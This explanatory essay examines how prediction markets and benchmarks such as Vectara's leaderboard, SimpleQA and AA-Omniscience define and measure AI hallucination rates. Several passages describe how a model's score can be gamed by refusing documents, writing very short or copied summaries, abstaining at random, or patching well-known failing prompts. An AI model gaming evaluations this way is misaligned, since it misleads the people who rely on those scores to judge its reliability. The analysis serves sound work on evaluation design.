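The market *AI honesty #1* is about whether AI that doesn't "hallucinate random nonsense" will exist by 2027. A trader asked what would happen if one model avoided hallucinations by sticking to documents it had retrieved, while other widely used models still made things up. The creator answered that he would settle on Yes if the careful model was also state of the art, but that a model "only good at not hallucinating" would not count. This rule excludes systems that are reliable because they attempt very little. It also excludes a trustworthy but otherwise unremarkable reference tool, even though many readers would be glad to have one.

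### Prompts chosen to cause errors

If a single hallucination can decide a question, the outcome depends on how many prompts people try as well as on the product's hallucination rate. The product in the table, which hallucinates in 1.5 percent of its answers, has a 50 percent chance of at least one hallucination after 46 unrelated prompts and about a 99 percent chance after 300. A product would need a hallucination rate of roughly 1 in 14,000 to have an even chance of getting through 10,000 prompts without a hallucination.

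These figures assume ordinary prompts, but those trying to break a model ask about obscure people, put false premises in their questions or reuse prompts that recently worked. They also share the failures they find. If a new product is ten times as reliable as the old one but a hundred times as many people are trying to make it fail, more failures will circulate than before. Under the prompt rule, the creator of the "fixed problem" markets would then find it easier to resolve them No, even though the typical user would encounter far fewer hallucinations.

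Still, the rule is practical, because a resolver can paste a prompt into a chatbot and read the reply without relying on a company's figures or paying for a test. It also fits one ordinary meaning of "fixed". Most people who hear that a leaking pipe has been fixed expect no leak at all, rather than a leak reduced by 95 percent. A low average error rate on common questions is also little comfort to someone asking an unusual one.

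This criterion can hardly ever produce a Yes, even when most people would say hallucinations had been largely eliminated. At a rate of 1 in 14,000, for example, someone who asked ten questions a day would meet a hallucination about once in four years. A single prompt can also stop producing a hallucination without the model becoming more reliable overall. Developers read public posts about failures and can correct a well-known one within days, while thousands of similar prompts continue to cause errors.

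Ordinary prompts avoid most of this if someone draws a fair sample of them and counts every answer. That costs money, and only the company that runs a product has a full record of what its users ask. A resolver who wants a hallucination rate for everyday use must therefore rely on the company or on an outsider's guess of what those users ask. Adversarial prompts are far less representative, but anyone can check them.

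Part of the problem is that a model can give different replies to the same prompt. A prompt might cause a hallucination in only one attempt out of ten. A resolver who tries it once will probably see a correct reply, while one who tries it seven times has a slightly better than even chance of seeing at least one false reply. Unless the rule fixes the number of attempts, the number the resolver chooses affects the outcome.

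### How much the resolver decides

Under Metaculus' guidelines, only administrators resolve questions, not the people who write them. Moderators using the site's *Question Approval Checklist* confirm that either the administrators or an external third party will have sole authority to resolve a question. The guidelines also require resolution criteria that leave little room for discretion.

Manifold takes nearly the opposite approach. Its moderators follow a document whose aims include preserving the creator's autonomy. They may correct a creator's ruling that everyone agrees is wrong. But if there is room for interpretation and the ruling is "defensible, even if poorly", they may only comment, and the ruling stands. If the creator has disappeared and it is unclear how to read the criteria, three moderators must all agree on one reading, or they cancel the market.

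Creators may trade in their own markets, so some have a stake in the result. Moderators are supposed to give only a warning the first time a creator profits heavily from an ambiguous ruling, unless the creator is very obviously cheating. In a market on whether hallucinations are "fixed", almost any ruling between 2023 and 2028 would probably have been defensible.

So a trader has to forecast the creator's decision as well as the technology. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that hallucinations become rare by the deadline. If they do, she expects the creator to resolve the market to Yes with a probability of 80 percent. If they don't, she thinks there is still a 20 percent chance that he will be impressed enough to choose Yes. Her overall probability of a Yes resolution is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38 percent. If she became certain that hallucinations would not become rare,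 it would still be 20 percent. If the price matched her estimates, an observer who read it as the chance that hallucinations become rare would get 38 percent instead of 30 in the first case and 20 percent instead of 0 in the second.

Traders can reduce this uncertainty by asking the resolver questions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* reported that asking the resolver about hypothetical cases was usually more profitable than trying to guess the resolver's thinking. The commenter also warned that some resolvers have a history of favouring their own positions. Asking helps only if the resolver replies and sticks to the answer. Every clarification also changes the market for traders who have already bought shares.

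Some question creators are open about relying on judgment. The creator of *AI honesty #1* promised to resolve the question Yes if his "subjective impression" was that models basically no longer hallucinated, or if a reasonable benchmark appeared and models did very well on it. When traders asked what "very well" meant, he said he wanted models to match humans at avoiding blatant mistakes about the conversation itself, such as telling a user who had written "blue" that she had written "red". He expected models to do much better than people on facts that anyone can easily look up.

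This makes humans the reference model, and traders disagreed about how often people hallucinate. The creator thought that the people he knew rarely did. Another trader replied that people confuse red with blue often enough that his house painter had confirmed every colour in writing and again by telephone. Neither gave a rate. On 25 March 2026, the market's price on Manifold was 40 percent, with 44 traders. Such prices can also move for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2024, one trader sold his No shares because Manifold was about to cut mana to a tenth of its value.

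The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini defined hallucination in more detail. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers to put probabilities on a list of questions, including whether the best systems would still "regularly" hallucinate. A user copied that question to Manifold. Under the question's rules, an error counts as a hallucination only if the model makes up something completely detached from reality, such as a citation of a book that doesn't exist. Citing a real book with the wrong year doesn't count, although it would under the broad definition.

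Carlini's definition narrows what counts as a hallucination, but the threshold for how often they must occur is loose, because "regularly" means often enough that "it matters". The question's creator would use a good benchmark to resolve it if one existed, and otherwise would go mainly by whether researchers as a whole still believed there was a problem. In April 2025, the price was 61 percent for models still hallucinating regularly on 1 January 2027 and 42 percent for 1 January 2030. Only six people had traded, for a total of 54 mana, so these prices are little more than a few individuals' opinions.

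### Two narrower markets

One trader in the "fixed problem" markets proposed settling them with SimpleQA, a set of short trivia questions that OpenAI published to test factual accuracy. Another creator built a Manifold market around the test, *Before 2027, will OpenAI release a frontier model*. It resolves Yes if a frontier model, roughly one of OpenAI's most capable, declines to answer at least five times as often as it answers wrongly. The model must have no access to the internet or to any database of facts. The creator relies mainly on OpenAI's evaluations and will accept other people's if the company stops using the test.

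Anyone can apply this rule by dividing the published figures, without an older reference model or a judgment about what matters. According to the market's description, GPT-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it replies, had a ratio of 1 to 8, while the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini was near 2 to 1. Of the questions they did not get right, GPT-5-thinking bluffed on about 89 percent and GPT-5-thinking-mini on about a third. A model with a ratio of 5 to 1 would bluff on one in six.

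OpenAI could reach a ratio of 5 abstentions to 1 wrong answer without teaching a model any new facts. Take a hypothetical model with GPT-5-thinking's ratio, which gives 550 right answers and 400 wrong ones on 1,000 questions and abstains on 50. Suppose the developers make it more cautious, so that it withholds one right answer for every three wrong ones. After withholding 308 wrong answers and 103 right ones, it would abstain on 461 questions and answer 92 wrongly, which is just over 5 to 1. For trivia, it is probably worth losing almost a fifth of the right answers to remove more than three quarters of the wrong ones.

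The ratio alone doesn't guarantee reliability. A model that gets 100 of 1,000 questions right, abstains on 750 and answers 150 wrongly also has a ratio of 5 to 1, even though 60 percent of its attempted answers are false. A model that gets 980 right and 20 wrong without ever abstaining has a ratio of zero and fails. The creator excludes results that seem "obviously rigged", and gives as examples a model with 100 percent accuracy and one that declines every question. The second example covers the always-abstaining model that Kalai and colleagues describe. Neither example clearly covers the model with 750 abstentions, so the creator would have to decide whether it counts.

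He also didn't define "frontier model". A trader assumed that the term excluded specialised small models, which could matter if OpenAI's smaller models reach the ratio first. The bigger problem is that the question is less relevant to ordinary use, because people who ask ChatGPT a factual question can have it search the web, and few of them ask for obscure trivia. A Yes resolution would be good evidence that OpenAI had taught a model to admit ignorance, but much weaker evidence about how often its users read something false.

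The Manifold price was 51 percent on 16 December 2025 and 63 percent on 7 March 2026, with a deadline at the end of 2026. Only five traders had taken part by March. At least one was a bot, which bought 25 mana of Yes shares and estimated the probability at about 60 percent, partly because the smaller model had already come close. With so little money involved, the price is weak evidence of what informed people expect.

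The blogger Scott Alexander chose deliberately difficult prompts instead of a benchmark, but added more safeguards than the "fixed problem" creator did. His Manifold question *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?* resolves Yes if Marcus, or someone in his role, can find three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could certainly answer but a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. Alexander excludes "bizarre hacking-like tricks" such as SolidGoldMagikarp, an odd string of letters that some older models could not process properly.

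Because a chatbot has to fail a question at least half the time, a single unlucky reply can't settle the market, and requiring three questions makes it harder to win with one famous puzzle. The number of attempts per question is still undecided. If a chatbot fails a question 40 percent of the time and Marcus asks it ten times, it has about a 37 percent chance of failing at least five times. With 20 such questions to choose from, he could expect about seven to qualify by luck. Asking each question 100 times would eliminate nearly all of those seven.

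Traders found other gaps. Marcus had written that a bright and patient seven-year-old could solve the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs between pegs. The shortest solution takes 255 moves. One trader solved it without mistakes, but found it so tedious that he doubted an average teenager would finish. He pointed out that the result might depend on whether a teenager "could" or "would" answer correctly. Others argued about chess, in which models sometimes invent pieces, and about whether a teenager could keep track of a game displayed as plain text.

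Traders also disagreed about products that let models run code. These models can count the letters in "strawberry" correctly, and one trader considered such problems solved. Another replied that models often don't use code unless the user tells them to, so the errors would still count. The exception for tricks caused so much doubt that somebody created a duplicate market without it. One trader was 99 percent sure that markets of this sort would resolve according to the general mood at the time.

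Even with perfect wording, Alexander's market would be a poor measure of hallucinations. A chatbot that makes an illegal move in a puzzle has failed, but it has not necessarily made a false claim about the world. The most harmful errors are often ones that no teenager could detect. If a lawyer asks for precedents and the chatbot invents a court case, that is a serious hallucination, but the request would never qualify as an "extremely obvious" question. Chatbots could therefore stop making egregious errors by 2028 and still invent citations.

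The market has been far more active than the one on SimpleQA, with 353 traders and about 130,000 mana of trading by 14 October 2025, when the price was 43 percent. This activity makes the price harder for one person to move, though one trader had put 7,000 mana on No at 39 percent. Another trader, who generally bet on slow AI progress, agreed that OpenAI's o3 model was already hard to catch in a mistake, and said it was uncertain how the market would resolve even if it closed that day.

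## Vectara's leaderboard: errors when summarising a supplied document

A question writer can name a published table of hallucination rates to avoid depending on anyone's general impression. The software company Vectara has kept one since November 2023. The table ranks language models by how often their summaries contain something the source document doesn't support. Vectara has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations.

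Vectara gives the model each article and asks it to write a summary using only the information in the article. A classifier, a program trained to sort texts into categories, then compares the summary with the article and scores it from 0 to 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries below that threshold. The rate is response-level, so a summary with one invented detail can count the same as a summary with five.

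Vectara calls the classifier HHEM, short for Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. It has a commercial version and a free one, which Vectara built on Flan-T5-base, a small language model from Google. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) explains that the company doesn't use human graders because they would have to start again whenever a new model came out, and outsiders couldn't repeat their work. Vectara also argues that detecting a hallucination is much easier than building a model that never produces one, provided the grader has the source document. Without the document, the grader would need roughly as much knowledge as the models it was testing.

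In 2023 Vectara asked each model to summarise 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. For 169 of them, at least one model refused because harmless words had set off its content filter, so Vectara calculated error rates from the 831 documents that every model had summarised. This compared the models on the same documents, but leaving some out could make a model look more accurate than it was. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4 on the shared documents but was about 0.3 percentage points worse when Vectara compared the two on all their summaries.

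Since late 2025 Vectara has calculated each model's hallucination rate from only the articles that model summarises, and it publishes the share answered next to the rate. Its main launch chart includes only models that answered at least 95 percent. A model can still lower its rate by refusing some articles. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10 articles in 100 but refuses five of those ten. It answers 95 percent, and its rate falls from 10 percent to 5 in 95, or 5.3 percent.

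A model could also avoid errors by writing almost nothing, so in 2023 Vectara filtered out very short answers. The leaderboard does not penalise copying, because it measures consistency with the source and not the quality of the summary. Vectara acknowledges that a program that pasted sentences from the article would have a hallucination rate of zero.

### The first table

In Vectara's results of November 2023, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had hallucination rates of 3.0 percent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model, had 3.5 percent. A version of Google's PaLM tuned for conversation, listed as Palm-Chat, had a rate of 27.2 percent, and another version of PaLM had 12.1 percent. People often quote these results as 3 percent for ChatGPT and 27 percent for PaLM, but each figure belongs to particular versions.

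The length of the summaries probably explains much of the difference between the two versions. Palm-Chat's summaries averaged 221 words and the other version's 36, while GPT-4's averaged 81. A longer summary has more room for errors. If errors are spread evenly through the text, Palm-Chat's rate at GPT-4's length would be 1 − 0.728^(81/221), or about 11 percent, and the other version's would be about 25 percent, which reverses their order. The assumption is crude, and the classifier may not treat long and short summaries alike, but writing shorter summaries clearly lowers a response-level rate.

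### The same summaries under a new grader

The best model on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2025) had a hallucination rate of 0.6 percent in August 2025. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini, both from early that year, had rates of 0.7 and 0.8 percent. GPT-4's rate in 2023 was 3.0 percent, so this looks like a four- or fivefold improvement.

Part of the fall came from a change of classifier. Vectara had replaced the original HHEM with a new version, which Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* presents as better at detecting hallucinations than GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. Six models from the 2023 table appear in the 2025 one with exactly the same average summary length and the same share of documents answered, so Vectara almost certainly kept their old summaries and scored them again.

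| Model | Rate in November 2023, original classifier | Rate in August 2025, HHEM-2.1 | Average words, both tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% | 81.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% | 84.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% | 84.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% | 82.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% | 119.9 |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% | 87.5 |

Claude 2's rate doubled and GPT-4's fell by two fifths, although apparently neither model had written anything new. Dividing GPT-4's rate in the old table by the best rate in the new one gives a fivefold improvement, but using the newer classifier for both gives a threefold one. GPT-4's rate was only 2.25 times that of OpenAI's own best model, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, which is short of the fivefold reduction in the Metaculus question.

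### Harder documents

By late 2025 the leading models had similar scores, and Vectara replaced the documents. The new set has 7,731 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport, some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). About half are fairly simple, such as a news article on panic attacks. The others are more complex, like Vectara's example from a technical manual, which describes how the voltages on a chip's pins determine how it starts up. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the grades.

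The rates went up sharply for several well-known models. The table compares the August 2025 results with those Vectara published when it launched the new set. Gemini 3 Pro had only just come out then, so the table has no models from 2026.

| Model | Old documents, August 2025 | New documents, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on the reasoning setting | over 10% |
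| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not yet released | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not yet released | 13.6% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b offers the cleanest comparison because anyone can download the model, so OpenAI could not have quietly changed it between the two tests, as it can with ChatGPT. Its hallucination rate still more than quadrupled. The new documents probably account for most of the increase, because within the new set, rates are higher for difficult articles than for simple ones and generally rise with article length. Some of the increase may come from the prompt, which Vectara also reworded to forbid inference and limit a summary to 20 percent of the article's length.

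Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's hallucination rate hardly changed with the new documents and was the lowest at the launch. On the old set, its rate had been slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b's. Many of the models that did badly reason at length before replying, and they may add inferences that the article doesn't support. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3-mini also reasons before replying and had one of the lowest rates on the old documents.

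### Why a forecast has to freeze the version

Suppose a forecaster had asked in September 2025 whether GPT-5's hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard would be below 5 percent at the end of the year. Every version of GPT-5 in the August table, including the small ones, was below 5 percent, so Yes would have seemed very likely. After Vectara changed the documents, GPT-5's listed rate was above 10 percent. A resolver would have answered No using the live page but Yes using the August table.

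To prevent this, the question has to specify the document set, the classifier and the prompt, or name a saved copy of the table that fixes all three. A saved copy is enough for models already in the table. For a future model, somebody has to run the old test, and Vectara has little reason to do so once it has switched to a new one.

A relative threshold avoids the problem only if the reference model stays in the table. When Vectara launched the new set, it left out models it believed were no longer widely used.

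As a fallback, the resolver could run the old test independently, because Vectara published the old documents and summaries. But Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* states that the leaderboard uses the commercial classifier. An outsider using the free version might get a different rate, and the rescored summaries of Claude 2 suggest how much two classifiers can differ. Developers can also train on public documents, which makes the test easier to game over time. A question writer must either accept some of this risk or allow the successor test and admit that the threshold may become much harder to meet.

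### How well the classifier agrees with people

Vectara's defence of its grader depends on the scores correlating highly with human judgments. When researchers compared similar detectors with human annotators on deliberately difficult summaries, the agreement was poor. The best detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on bad and good summaries) of 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers also added the labels "questionable" and "benign" for summaries that fell between sound and unfaithful, so part of the disagreement is about what to count as an error.

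Results on difficult summaries don't carry over directly to the leaderboard, where most summaries are probably easy to judge. The classifier flagged only 0.7 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that, but it could have missed a lot of bad ones. The real rate could therefore be well above or below 0.7 percent. If the classifier caught only half of the bad summaries and raised no false alarms, the real rate would be 1.4 percent. If it caught all of them but wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the good ones, the real rate would be about 0.2 percent.

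Chance adds to the uncertainty. On 1,000 short documents, a rate of 0.7 percent means seven flagged summaries, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.4 percent. That range includes the rates of the next 12 models in the August 2025 table, so the order of the leading models on the old set is weak evidence of which makes the fewest errors. The new set is large enough to reduce this problem a good deal, with an interval of about 0.4 percentage points either side of a rate of 3.3 percent. A larger sample does not correct the classifier's mistakes, however.

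A threshold of 20 percent is much less sensitive to the classifier's errors. In 2023 the classifier flagged 3 percent of GPT-4's summaries. For the real rate to have been 20 percent, it would have had to miss at least 85 percent of the summaries that contained hallucinations.

### What a faithful summary leaves open

The classifier checks a summary only against the article, so a summary that repeats a wrong date from the article passes, and one that silently corrects the date should fail. This suits someone who wants to know what a contract or a medical record contains, but not someone who wants the real date. A summary can also pass if it omits the article's most important sentence, such as a warning about a drug's side effects, because the article supports everything the summary includes.

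Vectara's own figures give reason to doubt its original claim that the rate is a good analogue of how truthful models are overall. In its August 2025 table, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are almost level at 1.8 and 1.9 percent, though OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 was 19 percentage points better at avoiding false statements about the world. Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has a lower rate (3.7 percent) than Claude Opus 4.1 (4.2 percent), then Anthropic's most capable model. Hardly anyone would trust the smaller model to answer a factual question from memory. Vectara's other claim, that the rate indicates how well models summarise search results, is more plausible.

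If Suleyman's 20 percent referred to summaries of short news stories, models met it almost at once. In November 2023, five months after his prediction, all 12 models in Vectara's table except Palm-Chat were below 20 percent. Claude 2 was still below 20 percent when it was later scored more strictly, and Gemini 3 Pro is below it on the harder documents. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the best models had probably passed the threshold on this task before Suleyman made his prediction.

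## SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience: how abstentions change the rate

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience are two widely used tests of factual knowledge. They ask short questions that a model must answer from memory, whereas Vectara's test gives it a document to summarize. Models make far more errors when answering from memory, and some abstain on more than half of the questions. Counting abstentions differently can double a model's hallucination rate on these tests, but it makes little difference for summaries.

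SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in late 2024, has 4,326 questions, each with one short answer that should not change over time. One asks who received the IEEE's Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how people working for OpenAI wrote the questions. They checked each question against four replies from the company's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one reply was wrong. A second person then answered it independently, and OpenAI dropped it if the two answers differed.

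This selection guarantees fairly high error rates for OpenAI's models of that period. GPT-4o answered 61 percent of the questions incorrectly. The questions were also hard for other companies' models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose replies played no part in the selection, got 29 percent right.

ChatGPT grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted by comparing it with the reference answer. An error counts as incorrect even if the model hedges. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. An answer that names Wout Weghorst but adds that the model thinks Virgil van Dijk scored too, though it isn't sure, is marked incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader about two.

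The reference answers are less reliable than the grader. A third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and Wei and colleagues estimated from the disagreements that about 3 percent of the questions were flawed. For example, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Even a model that made no factual errors would be marked wrong on a few such questions, so an error threshold of 1 percent would make little sense on this test.

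### The corrected set

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google found more faults in SimpleQA and built a smaller set of 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also resolved conflicts between sources and gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. Under the old rules, the grader had marked a model wrong for answering that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, because the reference answer was 2,111,578.

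These corrections made the test easier, so Haas and colleagues then dropped 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly. That step alone lowered the main score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.4 to 55.6. The general level of error on a test like this depends partly on how hard its designers chose to make it, so a forecaster who picks an error threshold is also betting on that choice.

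### Three rates from the same answers

The table shows three hallucination rates calculated for each of five models. Kalai and colleagues published the results for GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, both OpenAI models, on the original SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues tested the other three models on SimpleQA Verified. None of the models could search the web.

| Model | Right | Abstentions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted answers | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
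|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 5.4% | 43.7% | 46.2% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 1.1% | 43.6% | 44.1% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 64.5% | 16.3% | 45.9% | 20.2% |

GPT-5 gave a false answer to 44 percent of all questions. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a false answer to 89 percent and abstained on the rest.

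People use "hallucination rate" for both of these figures. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it means wrong answers as a share of all questions, and o4-mini's rate is 75 percent. Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience, divides the wrong answers by the number of questions a model did not answer correctly, which would give o4-mini 99 percent. A forecast that GPT-5's "hallucination rate" on SimpleQA Verified would be below 50 percent is right under OpenAI's formula and badly wrong under Artificial Analysis'.

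The choice of denominator also changes how the models rank. Of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest rate when errors are divided by attempted answers, but the third highest when they are divided by questions not answered correctly, because it almost never abstained. The order of GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini also depends on whether errors are divided by all questions or by attempted answers. GPT-5 Mini answered 23 percent of all questions wrongly, about half of GPT-5's share, but its answers were less reliable, since 57 percent of those it attempted were wrong, compared with 46 percent for GPT-5.

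### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that scores abstentions explicitly. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, medicine, business and software. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, revised or removed the ambiguous ones, and used results from leading models to make sure the set was hard. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

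Another language model grades the answers, and it has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for those that are nearly complete but not at the right level of detail. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* the partially correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions, Jackson and colleagues define two measures:

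- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts a point for each error. A model with as many errors as right answers scores zero.

A one-point penalty is mild. If a model has a probability *q* of being right, answering earns it *q* − (1 − *q*) points on average, so it could maximise its index by answering every question on which *q* is above 50 percent. Wei and colleagues had suggested that testers choose a penalty to suit the use. With a nine-point penalty, a model scores above zero only if more than 90 percent of its attempted answers are right. If the 20 percent in Suleyman's definition is applied to attempted answers, the corresponding penalty is four points.

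Even with the mild penalty, only three of the 36 models in the first results, published in November 2025, scored above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had a hallucination rate of 26 percent, compared with 64 percent for xAI's Grok 4, but it got only 16 percent of the questions right, while Grok 4 got 39 percent. These figures imply that about 58 percent of the answers Haiku attempted were wrong, compared with about half of Grok 4's, so the model with the lower hallucination rate was again less reliable when it answered.

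### The leading models of 2026

Scores rose quickly over the following year. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions and a new grader. It removed questions that were too easy and all those it had made public, so its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing scores across the two versions. The newest results in the table are from a copy of *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dated 1 November 2026.

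| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025, version 1 | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026, version 1 | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026, version 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026, version 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% | 54 |

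Artificial Analysis doesn't report every column, but the rest can be calculated from the published figures, apart from rounding. Fable 5.1 got 68 percent right and has a net score of 46, so it got 22 percent wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, solving *c* − 0.11 × (100 − *c*) = 54 for the percentage of right answers, *c*, gives about 59 percent. The rates in the column for attempted answers leave out partially correct answers, so they are slightly too high.

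Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test and also a high hallucination rate. GPT-5.5 had the same combination in April, when Artificial Analysis ranked it first for accuracy. It was wrong on 37 percent of the questions, but its hallucination rate was 86 percent because it rarely abstained when it couldn't answer correctly. The newsletter writer karozieminski had to explain to readers that the 86 percent is not a share of all answers.

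Anthropic's testing of another model shows a similar pattern. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model got 60.1 percent of a set of difficult factual questions right and was unsure about 12.9 percent. It got the remaining 27 percent wrong, which is about two thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

Google and Anthropic have roughly swapped places on hallucination rate. In the launch results (Artificial Analysis, 2025), Claude models had the three lowest rates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times that of the leader, Claude 4.5 Haiku. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon, while Anthropic's most accurate model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on most of the questions it doesn't get right. Both companies now have models that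 are much more accurate than those of 2025, so the swap probably reflects different choices about how readily their models should answer.

Argon's hallucination rate was only 4 percent, but it abstained or gave only a partial answer on at least half the questions. It is not among the top three for net score, so it scored no more than Fable's 46. Combined with the 4 percent rate, that means it answered at most about 48 percent of the questions correctly.

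At a threshold of 20 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon passes with all three denominators. Fable 5.1 fails with all three, though narrowly with two. Claude Opus 4.1, which had the best score a few weeks before the end of 2025, fails by a wide margin with all three. Even on the generous reading of "by 2025", Suleyman's deadline had passed at least nine months before Carbon appeared in these results.

### Meeting a threshold by abstaining

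If the hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly, though, a language model met the 20 percent threshold before 2025 began. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, answered only 19.6 percent of SimpleQA's questions wrongly because it abstained on three quarters of them. It answered 5 percent correctly. About four in five of the answers it attempted were wrong, so it would be hard to say its hallucinations were largely eliminated.

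A developer could get the same effect without teaching the model to recognize what it doesn't know. Suppose a filter randomly replaces half of GPT-5's answers to SimpleQA Verified with "I don't know". Out of 1,000 questions, the right answers fall from 509 to about 255 and the wrong ones from 437 to about 219. Errors as a share of all questions drop from 44 percent to 22. The hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it drops from 89 percent to 29. Replacing 63 percent of the answers would bring both rates to 20 percent or lower.

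The rate for attempted answers stays at 46 percent throughout, because abstaining by coin flip removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion. This stability is a good reason to prefer that rate, but a developer can still lower it by having the model decline questions it is less sure of. A model that answers only the ten questions it is surest of, and gets them all right, has a rate of zero even though it leaves the other 990 unanswered.

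Real models choose which answers to withhold better than the coin does, but not perfectly. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, answers with higher confidence were more often right, but the stated confidence was consistently too high. A more cautious version of such a model will therefore withhold some right answers too. If GPT-5 withheld one right answer for every three wrong ones, the ratio assumed earlier for the Manifold market on SimpleQA, it would have to answer about 50 percent of the questions instead of 95 percent to lower its error rate on attempted answers to 20 percent. It would then answer 40 percent of all questions correctly, down from 51 percent.

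Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an error does. A user who can look up the answer elsewhere loses a minute when the model abstains, but may lose much more when it answers wrongly. Kalai and colleagues say that errors are worse than abstentions, which seems right for most factual questions. But a user who gets "I don't know" half the time may well go back to a model that guesses.

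Scores that penalise errors don't fully solve the problem either. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that declined every question would have placed fourth in their first results, with a score of zero. They suggest halving the penalty, which would lower such a model's rank but would also mean that guessing raised a model's expected score whenever it had more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its general index of model quality, where they are worth 10 and 5 points out of 100, but a model that declined every question would still get the full 5 points for its hallucination rate.

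In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest hallucination rate on the old version of the test, 1 percent. A model that small can't know much about law or medicine, so it almost certainly declined nearly every question, much like the silent model.

A definition of "largely eliminated" that uses a test like this therefore has to set a minimum share of questions answered as well as a maximum error rate. Suppose at most 20 percent of attempted answers may be wrong and the model must answer at least 60 percent of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon, which answered about 63 percent, passes. Fable 5.1 fails because 24 percent of its attempted answers were wrong. If the minimum is 80 percent, neither passes, though Fable 5.1 could pass by withholding only about seven more answers per 100 questions, provided that three quarters of those were wrong. A minimum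 makes sense for SimpleQA, where every question is supposed to have an answer, but on a set that included unanswerable questions it would penalize models for admitting they don't know.

### What changes when the model can search

Web search makes SimpleQA easy, because the question writers had to supply web pages that contain the answers. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools do almost perfectly on the corrected set, and they recommend using that set only to test what a model remembers. A resolver who tested a product with search would probably see it pass even a strict threshold, while the same model without search could be wrong nearly half the time.

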